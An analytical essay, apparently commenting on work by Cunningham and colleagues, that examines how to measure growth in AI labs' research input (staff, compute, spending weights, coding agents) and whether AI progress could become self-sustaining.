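Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. The estimates come from Epoch AI, for 2023 to 2025, and from Whitfill and Wu's data for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff and warns that companies don't count them consistently.

Other sources give a wider range. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts staff growth at 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's data, the post gets 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. The first set of figures comes from market-research firms, which often report more employees than the press does, and the post's author doesn't know why.

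In the example, this uncertainty affects the index less than it would affect a headcount. Research input would have grown 2.55-fold if staff had grown 1.4-fold instead of 2-fold, and 3.21-fold if staff had tripled. Errors in the growth rate of compute matter more because compute has a weight of 70%.

No one has published a good series for experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the growth of the world's total AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in total capacity also slows to that rate, input in the example would grow 2.34-fold.

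A single company's research compute may not follow global capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. If chips got cheaper at the average rate since 2023, the 2025 spending would buy about 2.6 times as much compute as the 2024 spending. OpenAI's total compute spending has grown faster, roughly tripling each year, but it includes the cost of serving customers.

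### The return to research and the threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues want to know when AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that improvements in AI would be enough to speed up further improvements even if companies added no more staff or compute. In their model this happens when

return to research × b × 6.5 > 1

Here b is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from AI systems scoring one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 6.5 measures how much capability comes from better algorithms. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. A higher return to research lowers the b needed for progress to sustain itself.

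They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. Tripling is the top of their range for staff growth and slightly below their figure for compute. They don't know the spending shares, but the shares make no difference if staff and compute grow at the same rate. With a return of 1, the threshold for b is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The next table applies the same formula to the laboratory in the example, assuming again that efficiency triples.

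| Measure of research input | Growth in a year | Return to research | Threshold for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending-weighted index | 2.84× | 1.05 | 14.6% |
| Total spending ÷ outside wage | 2.53× | 1.18 | 13.0% |
| Headcount | 2× | 1.58 | 9.7% |
| Total spending ÷ own pay | 1.76× | 1.95 | 7.9% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that b has recently been about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

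By three of the four measures, 9% is below the threshold. It is above the threshold when spending is divided by own pay, and an analyst using that measure would conclude that AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. That conclusion would come entirely from a deflator that makes research input grow more slowly than both staff and compute. By headcount, 9% is still below the threshold, but by less than one percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in the survey.

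The choice of input measure should also affect the estimate of b. The fourfold gain applies to people's own work, and Cunningham and colleagues note that overall research effort tends to rise by less because labour is only part of research. In the example, staff have a weight of 30%, so making them four times as productive would multiply research input by 4^0.3, or 1.52. Spread over 16 points, that is 2.6% a point, far below the 14.6% threshold. Using 9% makes sense only if people are the sole input, which is the assumption behind a headcount. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

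Output is even more uncertain than research input. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. With research input growing 2.84-fold a year, those rates imply returns of 0.39 and 2.21. Better data on pay and compute would therefore narrow the range of possible returns, but not nearly enough to settle whether AI progress can accelerate by itself.

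### AI agents as research workers

The calibration leaves out the growth of AI systems that do research because Cunningham and colleagues had no data on what laboratories spend on running them. They expected these systems to account for a low share of spending, but that share was rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

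OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

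A headcount does not include any of this. Counting each agent-day as a human day would give OpenAI 4.1 times the research labour of its staff alone. That figure is much too high, because agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and they did very little high-level planning.

The spending-weighted index weights agents by their cost. At the median rate of $600 a day, a researcher's agents would cost $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If the researcher costs $2 million a year and staff take 30% of research spending, agents would account for about 2% of the budget. Their true cost would be lower, because the prices OpenAI charges customers include a profit margin. At $7,000 a day, the agents would cost $1.75 million a year, almost as much as the researcher who uses them.

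When an input grows very fast, the index depends heavily on the date of its weights. Suppose agents go from 0.02% of spending to 2% in half a year while all other inputs stay the same. Measured research input grows by 0.1% with the starting weights and by 9.6% with the final weights. Updating the weights continually gives 2%, which is the most defensible answer. An analyst with only one set of accounts a year could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

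Agents also improve, so the same compute may do more research each month. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Cunningham and colleagues treat this improvement separately from the amount of compute. In one version of their model, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect as 16% to 35% more compute for running agents, a range based on a 2023 study that they consider out of date. In log terms, the effect on total research effort is that gain multiplied by agents' share of spending. With a share of 2%, b would be only 0.3% to 0.6%. For agents alone to reach the 14.6% threshold, they would have to account for about half of research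 spending, even using the 35% figure.

Coding agents may reach that share sooner than it seems. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on them has been doubling roughly every month. If agents took 2% of the budget and other spending stayed the same, six more doublings would take them past half of it. That growth probably can't last, because agents and experiments compete for the same chips.

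Adding more agents may also bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that standard models overstate how far AI research can be split among workers, because someone must divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. An experiment at METR supports this. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

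### Laboratories that do not minimise costs

The spending shares are the right weights only if laboratories buy research as cheaply as they can. A race between companies doesn't by itself violate this condition, because a laboratory that wants twice as much research by next month still has a reason to choose the cheapest mix of people and chips that will deliver it.

The rule fails when a company pays its staff for something other than research, as Meta may have done in some of its 2025 offers. Staff then get too much weight in the index. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a company's spending still reflects its beliefs about which inputs are most useful. This seems right for ordinary hiring, but less so for the largest pay packages.

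Hiring can also raise the pay of existing staff. Suppose a laboratory must raise everyone's pay by 1% to attract 2% more researchers. Each new researcher then costs the laboratory 50% more than their own pay, so it will stop hiring while the last researcher still adds more value than they are paid. In the example, staff should then have a weight of 39% instead of 30%, and research input would have grown 2.71-fold instead of 2.84-fold.

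A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. If a laboratory wants more compute at the current price but can't get it, an extra dollar of compute would add more research than an extra dollar of pay, so compute should have a weight of more than 70%. When companies sign contracts for chips a year or more in advance, the weight can be wrong in either direction, because they may have too many or too few chips by the time the order arrives.

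None of these problems can change the result very much. If the laboratory used no other inputs, input in the example must have grown by a factor of between 2 and 3.3, whatever the weights. The return to research is then between 0.92 and 1.58, and the threshold for b is between 9.7% and 16.7%. Even the lowest threshold is above the 9% estimate of AI's current benefit.

Companies could also check the weights without relying on their budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 50% more from doubling the compute, the implied weight on staff would be 31%. Managers might be guessing, so it would be better, though expensive, to give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their results.
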